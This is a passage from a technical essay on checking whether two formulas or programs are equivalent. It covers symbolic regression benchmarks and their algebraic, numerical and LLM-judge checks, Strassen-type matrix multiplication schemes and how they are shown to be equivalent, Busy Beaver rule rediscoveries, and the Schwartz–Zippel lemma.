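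Missed matches may also have contributed to the first-stage failures. Xiong and colleagues describe one family of test systems as symmetric, and the 5 × 5 systems of the first stage probably belong to it. A symmetric matrix equals its transpose, so on these systems a program that computes Aᵀx − b scores the same as one that computes Ax − b. If the target is defined only for symmetric matrices, the two programs are equivalent, and a canonicalizer that does not account for symmetry will reject a correct program. If the target is defined for all square matrices, the rejection is right, but the search could not have distinguished the two programs by their scores. Xiong and colleagues do not report what the failed runs produced, so this is only one possible explanation.

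At least 95% of runs succeeded at the later stages, so at most one run in 20 could have been counted as a failure because of a missed match. Missed matches could have had a larger effect at the first stage, where four or five runs failed. Inspecting a sample of accepted pairs cannot reveal them, but reading the best program from each of those failed runs could, and each target at that stage is only two instructions long.

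## Recovering known formulas from data: the algebraic and the numerical check compared

RL4RLA accepts a program only if algebra and test runs agree, so its results do not show how well either check works alone. Researchers in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of data, have used each check alone and compared the two. For example, given the mass m, speed v and energy E of many moving objects, a symbolic regression program might try thousands of combinations of m, v and basic operations before finding E = ½mv². To test such programs, researchers generate data from a formula they already know, often one from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, and check whether the program recovers it.

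### Equal up to a constant

The usual definition of recovery comes from SRBench, a benchmark that La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues introduced in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). Let f be the target formula and g the formula that the program returns. SRBench counts g as a solution if the algebra library SymPy simplifies either f − g or f/g to a constant. g must not itself be a constant, which rules out trivial answers such as g = 0.

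This definition is looser than functional equivalence. If the target is ½mv², the formula mv² passes because the ratio is ½, and ½mv² + 7 passes because the difference is −7. Both give wrong energies, so they are false positives if "recovered" means "computes the same function". The definition is meant to credit a program for finding the right form even if a constant factor or offset is wrong.

The criterion accepts a formula with a wrong factor or a wrong offset, but not both, so mv² + 7 fails when the correct formula is ½mv². Matching is therefore not transitive. For example, mv² matches ½mv², and ½mv² matches ½mv² + 7, but mv² does not match ½mv² + 7.

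*Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) is stricter than SRBench and counts a formula as recovered only if its numerical constants match too. But SRBench's test is still used, for instance in *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), which reports numerical accuracy as a separate score.

### Matches that SymPy misses

SymPy fails to recognise some quite simple equivalences. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, lists several pairs that defeat the difference-or-ratio check. One pair differs only by the school identity for a difference of squares:

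v₁v₂ / (v₃(v₄² − v₅²)) and v₁v₂ / (v₃(v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅)).

Another consists of 0.39894·exp(−v²/2) and 0.39894/√exp(v²), two ways to write the bell curve.

Rounded decimal constants can also keep the algebraic check from matching equivalent formulas. The frequency of light from a moving source is v₁/(1 − v₂/c), where v₁ is the original frequency, v₂ the speed of the source and c the speed of light. A program can write this with the constant 1/c, about 3.3356 × 10⁻⁹, or multiply through and use c, about 2.9979 × 10⁸. The product of the two constants should be 1, but these rounded values give 0.99998. In exact algebra, the ratio of the two formulas therefore depends slightly on v₂ and never simplifies to a constant.

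These pairs come from SRSD, Matsubara and colleagues' version of the Feynman problems with realistic physical constants. Their paper, *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), states that the scoring assumes SymPy always converts a given equation to the same tree of operations. Martinek's examples show that SymPy does not always do this.

Missed matches can lower a program's score considerably. In *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026), an equation-finding program solves 74.1% of SRBench's 116 Feynman problems by the symbolic test, but 90.8% if a solution only has to agree with the target to within 10⁻⁹ on the test data. Most of the missed formulas contained a square root that the comparison failed to reduce to the target's form.

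Martinek's remedy is a list of accepted forms for each target. An accepted form may have at most 20% more operators and operands than the simplified target. During the search, software first discards any candidate whose relative error on test data is 10⁻⁸ or more. It simplifies the remaining candidates with SymPy, rounds their constants to five significant digits and checks whether the resulting forms are on the list. The software records any candidate that is not on the list. A person later decides whether to add it, and that decision applies to all later runs.

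With this method, the recovery rate of the widely used program SymbolicRegression.jl rose from 26.7% to 44.7%. Better recognition probably explains only part of the increase, because Martinek also changed the search. He allowed candidate formulas to be at most 50% longer than the target, which reveals some information about the answer, and he acknowledges that this introduces some bias.

Aldeia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated SRBench in *Call for Action*. They call simplification with SymPy unreliable and note that it can make a formula longer. Their version instead compares programs mainly by accuracy and formula size. This avoids having to check whether formulas are equivalent, but the benchmark no longer measures how often a program finds the known formula.

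### ERBench replaces algebra with random points

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) kept recovery as the main score but changed the check to a numerical one. The benchmark has 10,000 public formulas and 1,000 secret ones, and it uses SRBench's definition of a match. The software draws 1,000 random points with every variable between −100 and 100, computes f − g and f/g at each point, and accepts the pair if the standard deviation of either is close to zero. The paper does not give the tolerance.

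Kahlmeyer and colleagues treat the algebraic recovery rate as a lower bound on the true rate, reasoning that the algebraic check can err only by missing a match. They treat the numerical rate as an upper bound, reasoning that a test on random points can err only by accepting a wrong formula. If the two rates are the same in practice, a benchmark can use whichever check is faster.

To test the two checks, they paired each formula with an equivalent one and a non-equivalent one. They made the equivalent formula with SymPy, using operations such as expanding, factoring and splitting into partial fractions, and the non-equivalent one by replacing the variable x₀ with x₀ + 1. On the Feynman formulas, both checks classified every pair correctly. The algebraic check took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical one 0.03 seconds, so they adopted the numerical check. By that check, PySR, the Python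 version of SymbolicRegression.jl, recovered about 29% of the secret formulas, far more than any other program they tried.

At these rates, checking 1,000 formulas takes about 43 minutes with algebra and 30 seconds with random points. The experiment is good evidence for this difference in speed, but weaker evidence about accuracy because both kinds of partner were easy to classify.

SymPy itself produced the equivalent partners, using steps it can usually reverse. Search programs also return forms like 0.39894/√exp(v²), which none of those steps would produce. In the results for Vitrify Exact Learning, also on Feynman formulas, the two kinds of check differed by almost 17 percentage points. SRBench's simplification may explain part of that gap, since ERBench's algebraic check tries several strategies in turn.

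The non-equivalent partners differ greatly from their targets almost everywhere. Replacing x₀ with x₀ + 1 in x₀² changes the output by 2x₀ + 1, which ranges from −199 to 201 on the test interval. The chance that n tests miss a difference is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single test detects it. Here p is practically 1, so a handful of points would work as well as 1,000. For some formulas, the replacement does not produce a mismatch. If f is x₀ + x₁, the new formula differs from it by exactly 1 and counts as a match under the benchmark's definition. The Feynman set presumably contained no such case, since both checks scored 100%.

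### Near misses that random points accept

A harder test is to compare the formulas

x and x + exp(−(100x)²).

The extra term is a narrow bump. It reaches a height of 1 at x = 0 but exceeds 10⁻⁴ only where |x| is below about 0.03. That stretch covers 0.03% of the interval from −100 to 100, so 1,000 uniform points all miss it with probability

(1 − 0.0003035)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

A stricter tolerance helps little. Even if the software rejected any standard deviation above 10⁻⁹, it would accept the pair about 66% of the time, because the bump falls off quickly. More points help with one variable, where 10,000 reduce the chance of missing the bump to about 5%. With two variables and the bump exp(−100²(x² + y²)), reaching 5% takes about 41 million points. The algebraic check rejects the pair immediately, because the difference is not a constant.

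A search that penalises long formulas is unlikely to add such a bump, so the example shows a possible failure of the numerical check rather than a typical one. But near misses do occur in practice. *SymbolicArena* (2026) describes a run in which PySR found a formula that fits a standard test problem almost perfectly but is not equivalent to the target.

For the formula for light from a moving source, a plausible wrong answer could pass the numerical check. Suppose a program ignores the motion and returns just v₁. For speeds between −100 and 100 metres per second, v₂/c is at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the ratio of the two formulas has a standard deviation of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. A check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ therefore accepts v₁ however many points it uses. ERBench's public set includes 234 formulas from SRSD, so constants of this size arise there.

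The cause is the fixed test range, which Kahlmeyer and colleagues chose independently of the range where each formula is meant to apply. This choice helps expose approximations that are accurate only on small inputs. For example, x − x³/6 is very close to sin x near zero, but at x = 100 it gives about −167,000. A tester could keep this advantage and avoid the problem by drawing some points from each formula's natural range and others from outside it.

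Many formulas are also undefined over much of the fixed range. Kahlmeyer and colleagues use log(5 − √(x₀² + x₁²)) to illustrate how they choose sampling ranges for the training data. It has a real value only inside a circle of radius 5, which covers about 0.2% of the square that the recovery check samples. On average, about two of the 1,000 points are usable, and about 28% of the time exactly one is. If the software discards the others, it computes the standard deviation of a single number, which is zero, so any formula defined at that point would pass.

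The claim that the numerical check never misses a match holds only in exact arithmetic. ERBench's own test contains pairs like (x − 1)¹⁰ and its expanded form. At x = 1.1 the true value is 10⁻¹⁰, but the expanded form adds and subtracts numbers in the hundreds, which leaves a rounding error of around 10⁻¹³ and makes the ratio wrong by about one part in a thousand. Points closer to 1 give much worse errors, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 points falls within 0.1 of 1. Checking the difference instead does not help, because at x = −100 both values are about 10²⁰ and rounding alone can separate them by thousands. A check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would usually reject these two equal formulas.

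### What Richardson's theorem implies

Kahlmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no algebra system can settle every case, citing a 1968 theorem by Daniel Richardson. Richardson considered formulas in one variable, x, that combine rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every such formula, whether it equals zero for all x. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so no procedure can always decide whether two formulas are equal either.

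The proof translates equations in whole numbers into formulas of this kind. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had shown in 1961 that if unknowns may appear in exponents, no procedure can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. Take an equation P(m, n) = 0. The function

P(x, y)² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy)

is zero exactly when x and y are whole numbers that solve the equation, because sin(πx) is zero only at whole numbers. By multiplying the terms by suitable fast-growing factors, one can obtain a function F that drops below 1 somewhere if the equation has a solution and never does otherwise. Now consider

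|F − 1| − (F − 1).

This is zero wherever F is at least 1 and positive wherever F is below 1, so it is zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A final step replaces the variables with a single one. A procedure that could always tell whether an expression is zero everywhere would therefore decide which equations have solutions, and no procedure can do that.

Richardson's theorem, like Rice's, still allows a sound checker that sometimes returns no answer. ERBench's algebraic check counts every such case as a failure. Most benchmark formulas are far simpler than those in Richardson's proof, so when SymPy fails to match two forms of the bell curve, the cause is its simplification rules, not the theorem.

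### How algebra can accept a wrong formula

The algebraic check can give a false positive, contrary to Kahlmeyer and colleagues' claim, if the software applies a rule outside its conditions. For example, the rule √(x²) = x is correct when x is zero or positive, but for x = −3 the left side is 3. By default, SymPy treats x as complex and leaves √(x²) unchanged. It returns |x| if the user declares x real, and x if the user declares it positive. Some SymPy functions also have an option that applies such rules without checking their conditions. If a benchmark declares every variable positive, SymPy will match |x| with x, and random tests on positive data will also find them equal.

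One of Martinek's lists of accepted forms relies on the same rule. Leaving out a common factor, it includes

√(av₁² − 1/v₂²) and √(av₁²v₂² − 1)/v₂,

where a is a constant. These agree when v₂ is positive and have opposite signs when it is negative. In the underlying physics v₂ is a width, so accepting both is right. If negative values were permitted, it would be a false positive. ERBench's random points could not settle the matter, because a is about 10⁻¹⁸ here, and the quantity under the root is negative everywhere in the test range.

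SRBench's algebraic check also alters the formulas before it compares them. *Vitrify Exact Learning* describes how SRBench's code rounds constants to three decimals, which usefully turns a fitted 0.4999998 into 0.5. But rounding also turns x + 0.0004x³ into x. The two formulas differ by at most 0.0004 for inputs between 0 and 1, so a search on such data could easily return the longer one when the target is x. The check would then count it as a match, even though it gives 500 instead of 100 at x = 100.

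The same rounding would turn 1/c into zero and reduce v₁/(1 − v₂/c) to v₁. SRBench avoids this because its version of the problem supplies c as a variable. A benchmark that combined SRBench's rounding with SRSD's constants would accept v₁ in the algebraic check, and a numerical check on ERBench's random points could accept it too. In that case, requiring both checks to pass would not catch the error.

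Algebra systems also make mistakes. David Stoutemyer (1991), in *Crimes and Misdemeanors in the Computer Algebra Trade*, gave examples of systems that returned wrong results, including results that hold only for some values of the variables. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2014), in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, found that Mathematica miscalculated determinants of matrices with very large integer entries and could give different answers for the same matrix. They traced the problem by comparing its results with those from Maple.

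Algebra is still a reasonable check, but a benchmark that relies on it could follow it with test runs, as RL4RLA does. At 0.03 seconds per pair, the runs would add almost no time.

### A language model as judge

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 239 problems for systems that use language models to find equations. It also uses a language model to judge whether their answers match the target. Some of these systems return formulas as text and others return Python programs, which makes comparison by algebra awkward. The benchmark's software removes comments and replaces numerical constants with placeholders. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reasons in writing about whether the result is equivalent to the target and answers yes or no.

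Removing the constants changes the definition of a match again. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), the judge, GPT-4o, decides whether some choice of parameter values would make the returned formula equivalent to the target. Read literally, this rule would accept any formula that adds unnecessary terms with adjustable coefficients to the target. For example, x + a·exp(−(bx)²) would count as a recovery of x because the two are equal when a = 0. GPT-4o may not apply the rule so literally, but an agreed rule for extra terms would make its verdicts easier to interpret.

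To validate GPT-4o as the judge, two of the paper's authors assessed 130 randomly sampled problems themselves. Its verdicts matched theirs on 123 problems, or 94.6% (95% confidence interval about 89% to 97%).

High agreement with people is easier when matches are rare. The best system solved only 31.5% of the problems in one part of the benchmark and 28.1% in the other, and many systems scored far lower. If 26 of the 130 sampled pairs (20%) were true matches, a judge that always answered "not equivalent" would agree with people 80% of the time.

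Shojaee and colleagues do not report how many of the seven disagreements were wrong acceptances. If all seven were, GPT-4o would have accepted 33 pairs, 21% of them wrongly. If all seven were missed matches, it would have accepted 19 pairs, all correctly. Both cases give the same 94.6% agreement, so that figure cannot show whether recovery rates would be too high or too low.

As further support for the judge, Shojaee and colleagues report that systems with higher symbolic accuracy also predicted better on data outside the range they had fitted. This suggests that the judge's verdicts are informative on average, but it is weak evidence about any individual pair, since a formula can be nearly right and predict well without being equivalent.

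Language models may be particularly weak at detecting near misses. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model decide which candidate formulas to keep. They concluded that it could not reliably distinguish similar formulas whose errors differed only slightly. Fixed numerical criteria performed a little better and varied less between runs. Their model weighed both fit to data and plausibility, so the result does not transfer directly to a judge of equivalence. But once the constants have been removed, GPT-4o cannot detect a difference that depends on their values.

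*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses the same measure but replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge to improve accuracy. A stronger model may well make fewer mistakes, but the 94.6% agreement applies only to GPT-4o, and the two judges' scores are not directly comparable until someone runs both on the same pairs.

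## Matrix multiplication schemes: when every correct program gives the same output

Random tests can expose a wrong matrix multiplication formula, but they cannot show whether two correct programs use the same method. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. In exact arithmetic, both methods return the same product AB for every A and B. If a search system returns a fast multiplication program, a researcher has to compare its structure with that of Strassen's method to learn whether the system found that method, a disguised version of it or something new.

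Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A program can split each large matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks using the same method, and repeat this for smaller and smaller blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, ten rounds take 7¹⁰ multiplications (about 282 million) instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

### Seven products and 64 equations

Strassen's scheme first computes seven products:

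- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

It then adds and subtracts them to get the entries of C = AB:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Every scheme of this kind is a sum of r products. Each product has three sets of coefficients: u for the entries of A, v for the entries of B, and w for the entries of C that receive the result. For m₂, u is 1 for a₂₁ and a₂₂, v is 1 for b₁₁, and w is 1 for c₂₁ and −1 for c₂₂. All other coefficients are 0.

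To verify a scheme, choose one entry from each of A, B and C. Multiply the three matching coefficients within each product, and add the results over all r products:

u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + … + uᵣvᵣwᵣ.

The total must be 1 if the product of the chosen entries of A and B is a term in the chosen entry of C, and 0 otherwise. These conditions are the Brent equations. There are 4³ = 64 of them for 2×2 matrices, 9³ = 729 for 3×3 and 16³ = 4,096 for 4×4.

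The correct value of c₁₁ is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Here are five of its 16 equations for Strassen's scheme:

| Entries of A and B | Contributions to c₁₁ | Total | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁₁b₁₁ | +1 from m₁ | 1 | 1 |
| a₁₂b₂₁ | +1 from m₇ | 1 | 1 |
| a₂₂b₂₂ | +1 from m₁, −1 from m₇ | 0 | 0 |
| a₂₂b₁₁ | +1 from m₁, −1 from m₄ | 0 | 0 |
| a₁₂b₂₂ | −1 from m₅, +1 from m₇ | 0 | 0 |

A faulty candidate that subtracted m₇ instead of adding it would get −1 in the second row and 2 in the third.

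The Brent equations are a sound and complete test of correctness, because a scheme computes AB for all matrices exactly when every coefficient is right. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, used them to verify 62,029 schemes in exact arithmetic. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) presents a scheme with a machine-checked proof that covers arbitrary rings, not just the ordinary numbers.

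Running the program can also settle whether it is correct, if it has this form. Let A and B each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. There are 16 such pairs of 2×2 matrices, and each run returns four numbers, which are the totals in four of the Brent equations, so 16 runs check all 64 equations. But every correct scheme returns the same numbers in all 16 runs, so the outputs can't be used to identify which scheme the program uses.

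Whether a scheme is correct also depends on the arithmetic. If we replace every minus sign in Strassen's scheme with a plus, the coefficient of a₂₂b₂₂ in c₁₁ becomes 2 instead of 0. The altered scheme is still correct modulo 2, where 2 equals 0, but it gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers. Perminov ran some searches modulo 2 or 3 because the search is simpler in that arithmetic, then converted the results to ordinary fractions and kept only those that satisfied the Brent equations exactly.

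### Changes that leave a scheme the same

Perminov lists five kinds of change that turn a correct scheme into another correct scheme with the same number of products:

- **Reordering** computes the products in a different order.
- **Rescaling** multiplies the three sets of coefficients of a product by numbers that multiply to 1. For example, m₂ can become (2a₂₁ + 2a₂₂)(b₁₁/2).
- **Change of basis** applies the scheme to PAQ⁻¹ and QBR⁻¹ instead of A and B, where P, Q and R are invertible matrices. The result is P(AB)R⁻¹, and removing P and R gives AB.
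- **Cyclic shift** rotates the roles of A, B and C.
- **Transposition** uses the identity (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ.

Two schemes are equivalent in this sense if some sequence of these changes turns one into the other. This definition of "the same algorithm" is much stricter than functional equivalence, which all correct schemes satisfy.

A change of basis can make a scheme hard to recognize. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives an example in which Strassen's scheme acquires complex coefficients. If we multiply the second row of A by −i, where i is the square root of −1, and then apply the scheme, the first product becomes (a₁₁ − i·a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂). Multiplying the second row of the result by i undoes the change. Someone who saw only the new formulas might think the method needed complex numbers.

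The cyclic shift is less obvious. Take a third matrix D and consider the trace of ABD, the sum of its diagonal entries. This number stays the same if the three matrices rotate, so trace(ABD) = trace(BDA). Any scheme for AB also gives a formula for the trace, in which each product gains a third factor made of entries of D. For Strassen's scheme, m₂ and m₃ become

(a₂₁ + a₂₂) · b₁₁ · (d₁₂ − d₂₂) and a₁₁ · (b₁₂ − b₂₂) · (d₂₁ + d₂₂).

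The same three combinations of positions appear in both, shifted by one place. Rotating the whole scheme turns m₂ into m₃, m₃ into m₇ and m₇ into m₂. It cycles m₄, m₆ and m₅ in the same way and leaves m₁ unchanged. The rotated scheme is therefore Strassen's original with its products in a different order.

In 1978 Hans de Groote proved that all seven-product schemes for 2×2 matrices are equivalent. Any system that returns seven products satisfying the 64 equations has therefore rediscovered Strassen's scheme, even if its formulas look unfamiliar, and no further comparison is needed.

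The definition ignores how many additions a scheme uses. Strassen's formulas take 18 additions and subtractions, while a version by Shmuel Winograd takes 15. De Groote's theorem implies that they are the same algorithm under this definition, but a programmer who wants the faster one may reasonably distinguish them.

### Telling 3×3 schemes apart

For 3×3 matrices, the number of products no longer identifies the scheme. Julian Laderman published a 23-product scheme in 1976, and no one has found a scheme with fewer products for ordinary numbers. A program with 23 products could match Laderman's scheme or any of a very large number of others.

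One way to separate them is to compute an invariant, a quantity that none of the five changes can alter. The coefficients of each combination form a matrix. For a₁₁ + a₂₂ in Strassen's m₁, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 2. For a₂₁ + a₂₂ in m₂, the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the rank is 1. Multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices does not change its rank, so a change of basis preserves it.

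Each product has three ranks, one for each set of coefficients. Strassen's scheme has one product with ranks (2, 2, 2) and six with (1, 1, 1), while all eight products of the schoolbook method have ranks (1, 1, 1). The sorted list of these triples is the scheme's rank pattern. Because the cyclic shift and transposition can rearrange the three positions, Perminov sorts the list under each of the six arrangements and keeps the sorted list that comes first.

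Two schemes with different rank patterns are not equivalent, but two with the same pattern may not be equivalent either. An earlier collection by Heule and colleagues has 17,376 schemes, no two equivalent, but only 387 rank patterns. A checker that treated matching patterns as proof of equivalence would produce at least 381,000 false positives among pairs in that collection, even if the schemes were spread as evenly as possible over the patterns.

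Perminov's 62,029 schemes all have different patterns, so no two are equivalent. Perminov combines them with Heule and colleagues' collection, leaving out 771 whose patterns also occur in that collection or in another earlier one, and concludes that there are at least 78,634 non-equivalent schemes. But only 387 of the new schemes share a pattern with Heule and colleagues' schemes, so leaving out just those raises the minimum to 79,018.

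One of these schemes may be a rediscovery of another. In June 2026 Perminov found a scheme with 138 nonzero coefficients, when the public collections contained none with fewer than 139. In September a post on the KnotTheory.ai blog described a scheme that also has 138. The two have the same rank pattern, but one has 12 fractional coefficients and the other has 30. They could still be equivalent, because a change of basis can create or remove fractions, but Perminov did not check.

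A normal form could answer this question. It picks one representative from each class of equivalent schemes, so two schemes are equivalent exactly when their normal forms are identical. Unlike the algebraic simplification in the earlier cases, this canonicalization is both sound and complete. Comparing 17,376 schemes in pairs takes about 151 million comparisons, but with normal forms a program only has to compute 17,376 forms and look for duplicates. Perminov cites a published method for computing normal forms but used only rank patterns, which are enough for a lower bound on the number of classes.

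### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

For 4×4 matrices, applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 products. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a reinforcement-learning system, found thousands of non-equivalent 4×4 schemes that also use 49. De Groote's theorem does not extend to this size, so a 49-product program need not be Strassen's scheme applied twice. A quick test is to compare rank patterns, since a scheme with a different pattern from the double scheme is a different scheme. Ranks multiply when a scheme is applied within itself, so the double scheme has one product with ranks (4, 4, 4), 12 with (2, 2, 2) and 36 with (1, 1, 1).

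AlphaTensor also found a 47-product scheme, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly revise programs, found a 48-product scheme that works for ordinary numbers. Its coefficients were complex numbers, so each operation takes more computation.

Dumas and colleagues asked whether an equivalent scheme could avoid complex numbers. They first looked for changes of basis that only shuffle the 48 products, and found a group of 32. These changes generate 16 of the products from one well-chosen product and the remaining 32 from another. The 32 changes are all combinations of four, so they needed a new basis in which those two products and four changes have only rational entries. They found one, and the resulting scheme works wherever division by 2 is possible.

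The rational scheme is more practical than AlphaEvolve's but equivalent to it by construction, and Dumas and colleagues present it as a variant rather than a new discovery. A person comparing the two lists of formulas would be unlikely to notice the equivalence.

AlphaEvolve's scheme might itself have been a rediscovery. In 2024 Igor Kaporin had published a 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices, also with complex coefficients. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, give a method that helps to settle the question. For each product, multiply its three coefficient matrices together and call the result M. A change of basis replaces M with XMX⁻¹, because the other basis matrices cancel. If the new scheme is real, XMX⁻¹ must equal its own complex conjugate, the matrix obtained by replacing i with −i. It follows that a single matrix S must satisfy

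SM = M̄S and SS̄ = I

for all the products at once, where the bar marks the complex conjugate and I is the identity matrix. If no such S exists, no real version of the scheme exists either. A simple consequence is that the trace of every M must be real, since a change of basis does not alter the trace.

AlphaEvolve's and Kaporin's 48-product schemes return the same product for every pair of matrices, but they are not equivalent, so AlphaEvolve did not rediscover Kaporin's scheme. Moran and colleagues prove that no real scheme is equivalent to Kaporin's, whereas AlphaEvolve's has a real equivalent, the rational version. They also prove that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no equivalent with whole-number coefficients, so the rational version must contain fractions.

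Research on 4×4 multiplication for ordinary numbers still centred on 48 products in late 2026. For example, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) covers the use of 48-product schemes on large matrices. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) searched the class containing AlphaEvolve's scheme for one with smaller rounding errors. Under one standard measure of the inputs, they lowered the growth of the error bound from about n^2.628 to n^2.335, where n is the size of the matrices. At n = 1,024, the new bound is nearly eight times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

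With rounding, then, even two equivalent schemes can differ in their last digits, whereas in exact arithmetic two non-equivalent schemes agree perfectly.

### Fifteen rediscoveries in the Busy Beaver problem

Researchers face a similar problem when they compare descriptions of how a machine behaves. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest run of any Turing machine, a simple computer, of a given size that starts with a blank tape and eventually stops. Some machines run too long to simulate, so researchers look for rules that summarize many steps at once.

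For a machine called Antihydra, let A(a, b) stand for a tape with a block of a ones, a zero and a block of b ones, with the machine at the right-hand end. One rule is

A(a, 2b) → A(a + 2, 3b + 2).

It takes A(2, 8) to A(4, 14) in 111 machine steps. All correct sets of rules for a machine agree with its behaviour, but they can divide it up differently.

Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, built a system on Google's Gemini models that finds such rules and proves them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For 15 machines, other people had already proposed rules or a partial analysis. The study calls all 15 "rediscoveries", but sorts them by how closely the new rules match the old ones:

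| Class | Relation to the earlier rules | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same rules, apart from small changes such as renaming | 2 |
| Reformulated | The same behaviour, usually divided into smaller steps | 8 |
| Different | A genuinely different set of rules, or no complete earlier set | 3 |
| Undetermined | Earlier rules that the researchers could not reproduce | 2 |

One of the system's new discoveries gives an example of a reformulation. One rule takes D(0, 2k + 1, 0) to P(2k + 4), and another takes P(w + 2) to D(0, 1, w), where D and P are two kinds of tape. Chaining them gives a single rule that takes D(0, 2k + 1, 0) to D(0, 1, 2k + 2) without listing the intermediate P(2k + 4).

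Two of the 15 therefore count as rediscoveries if the rules must be the same, and ten count if reformulations are allowed. Reporting the classes separately lets readers choose a definition, and the "undetermined" class is for cases where the evidence needed for a verdict is missing.

The sorting is less certain than the rules. Lean guarantees that each new rule is true of its machine, but Dos Santos and colleagues checked the correspondence with the earlier rules by simulation. Simulation can miss a difference, as their account of Antihydra shows. An early version of the rules fitted the recorded run but lacked the case in which the machine stops, which may not arise even after billions of steps. The system found the missing case by starting the machine from a tape it chose. Comparing two sets of rules requires similar tests, or a proof that each set follows from the other.

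### When a reworded program counts as new

A system that looks for new algorithms has to recognise when a candidate is only an old one in different words. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPINN*, used a language model to improve physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a physical equation. The model repeatedly rewrites one part of the current program, its parent. Before training a candidate, software compares the new part with the parent's version at three levels:

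1. the source text;
2. the syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code without comments or formatting;
3. a normalized syntax tree, which also replaces private names and literal constants with standard ones.

The software rejects the candidate if the two versions match at any level. This catches copies and programs that differ only in variable names or constants, but the comparison uses no algebra. The expanded form of the gradient step x − ηAᵀ(Ax − b) would count as new because its tree differs from that of the factored form. Strassen's scheme would also count as new if m₁ and m₂ were computed in the opposite order, although reordering is the first of the five changes that matrix multiplication researchers disregard.

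The check can also treat different functions as the same. For example, x² and x³ have the same normalized tree because they differ only in a constant. Yin and colleagues accept this because they want new mechanisms rather than new settings. They also acknowledge that passing the check does not prove that a program does anything new.

A later stage removes some of the reworded programs. The search keeps a candidate only if its error is lower than its parent's after training with the same budget and random seed. In exact arithmetic, a reworded program that makes the same random choices would have the same error as its parent and be rejected. In practice, rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps, and any reduction in error is enough, so the search could still keep a reworded program by chance.

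Comparing a candidate with its parent cannot show that the design is new to science, because it can differ from its parent and still copy a published method. Yin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported the structure of their main discovery, SLRC-PINN. In their tests, its average error was 55% lower than that of an ordinary network of about the same size, and it beat three related published designs. Those results are evidence that it works well on the test problem. Their claim of novelty depends on how thoroughly they searched the literature and which structural differences they consider important.

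## Mirage: random tests with a proved error bound

Sixteen test runs are enough to prove that a 2×2 matrix multiplication scheme is correct, because errors can occur in so few places in a scheme of that form. A few random runs don't prove that a more complicated program is correct, but for some kinds of program there is a proved limit on the chance of a false positive. Mirage, which searches for faster versions of the computations inside neural networks, uses tests of this kind to compare its candidates with the original.

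Ordinary random testing has no proved error bound, because usually nobody knows p, the share of inputs that reveal a difference. But two different low-degree polynomials can agree on only a small share of inputs, which gives p a lower bound.

### The Schwartz–Zippel lemma

The bound comes from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let f be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, and draw each of its variables independently and uniformly from a finite set S. Then f equals zero with probability at most

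d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S. The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so xy has degree 2.

With one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With two variables, let c(y) be the coefficient of the highest power of x, xⁱ. This coefficient has degree at most d − i, so it is zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it is not zero, fixing y leaves a polynomial of degree i in x alone, which is zero with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|, and the same argument extends to any number of variables.

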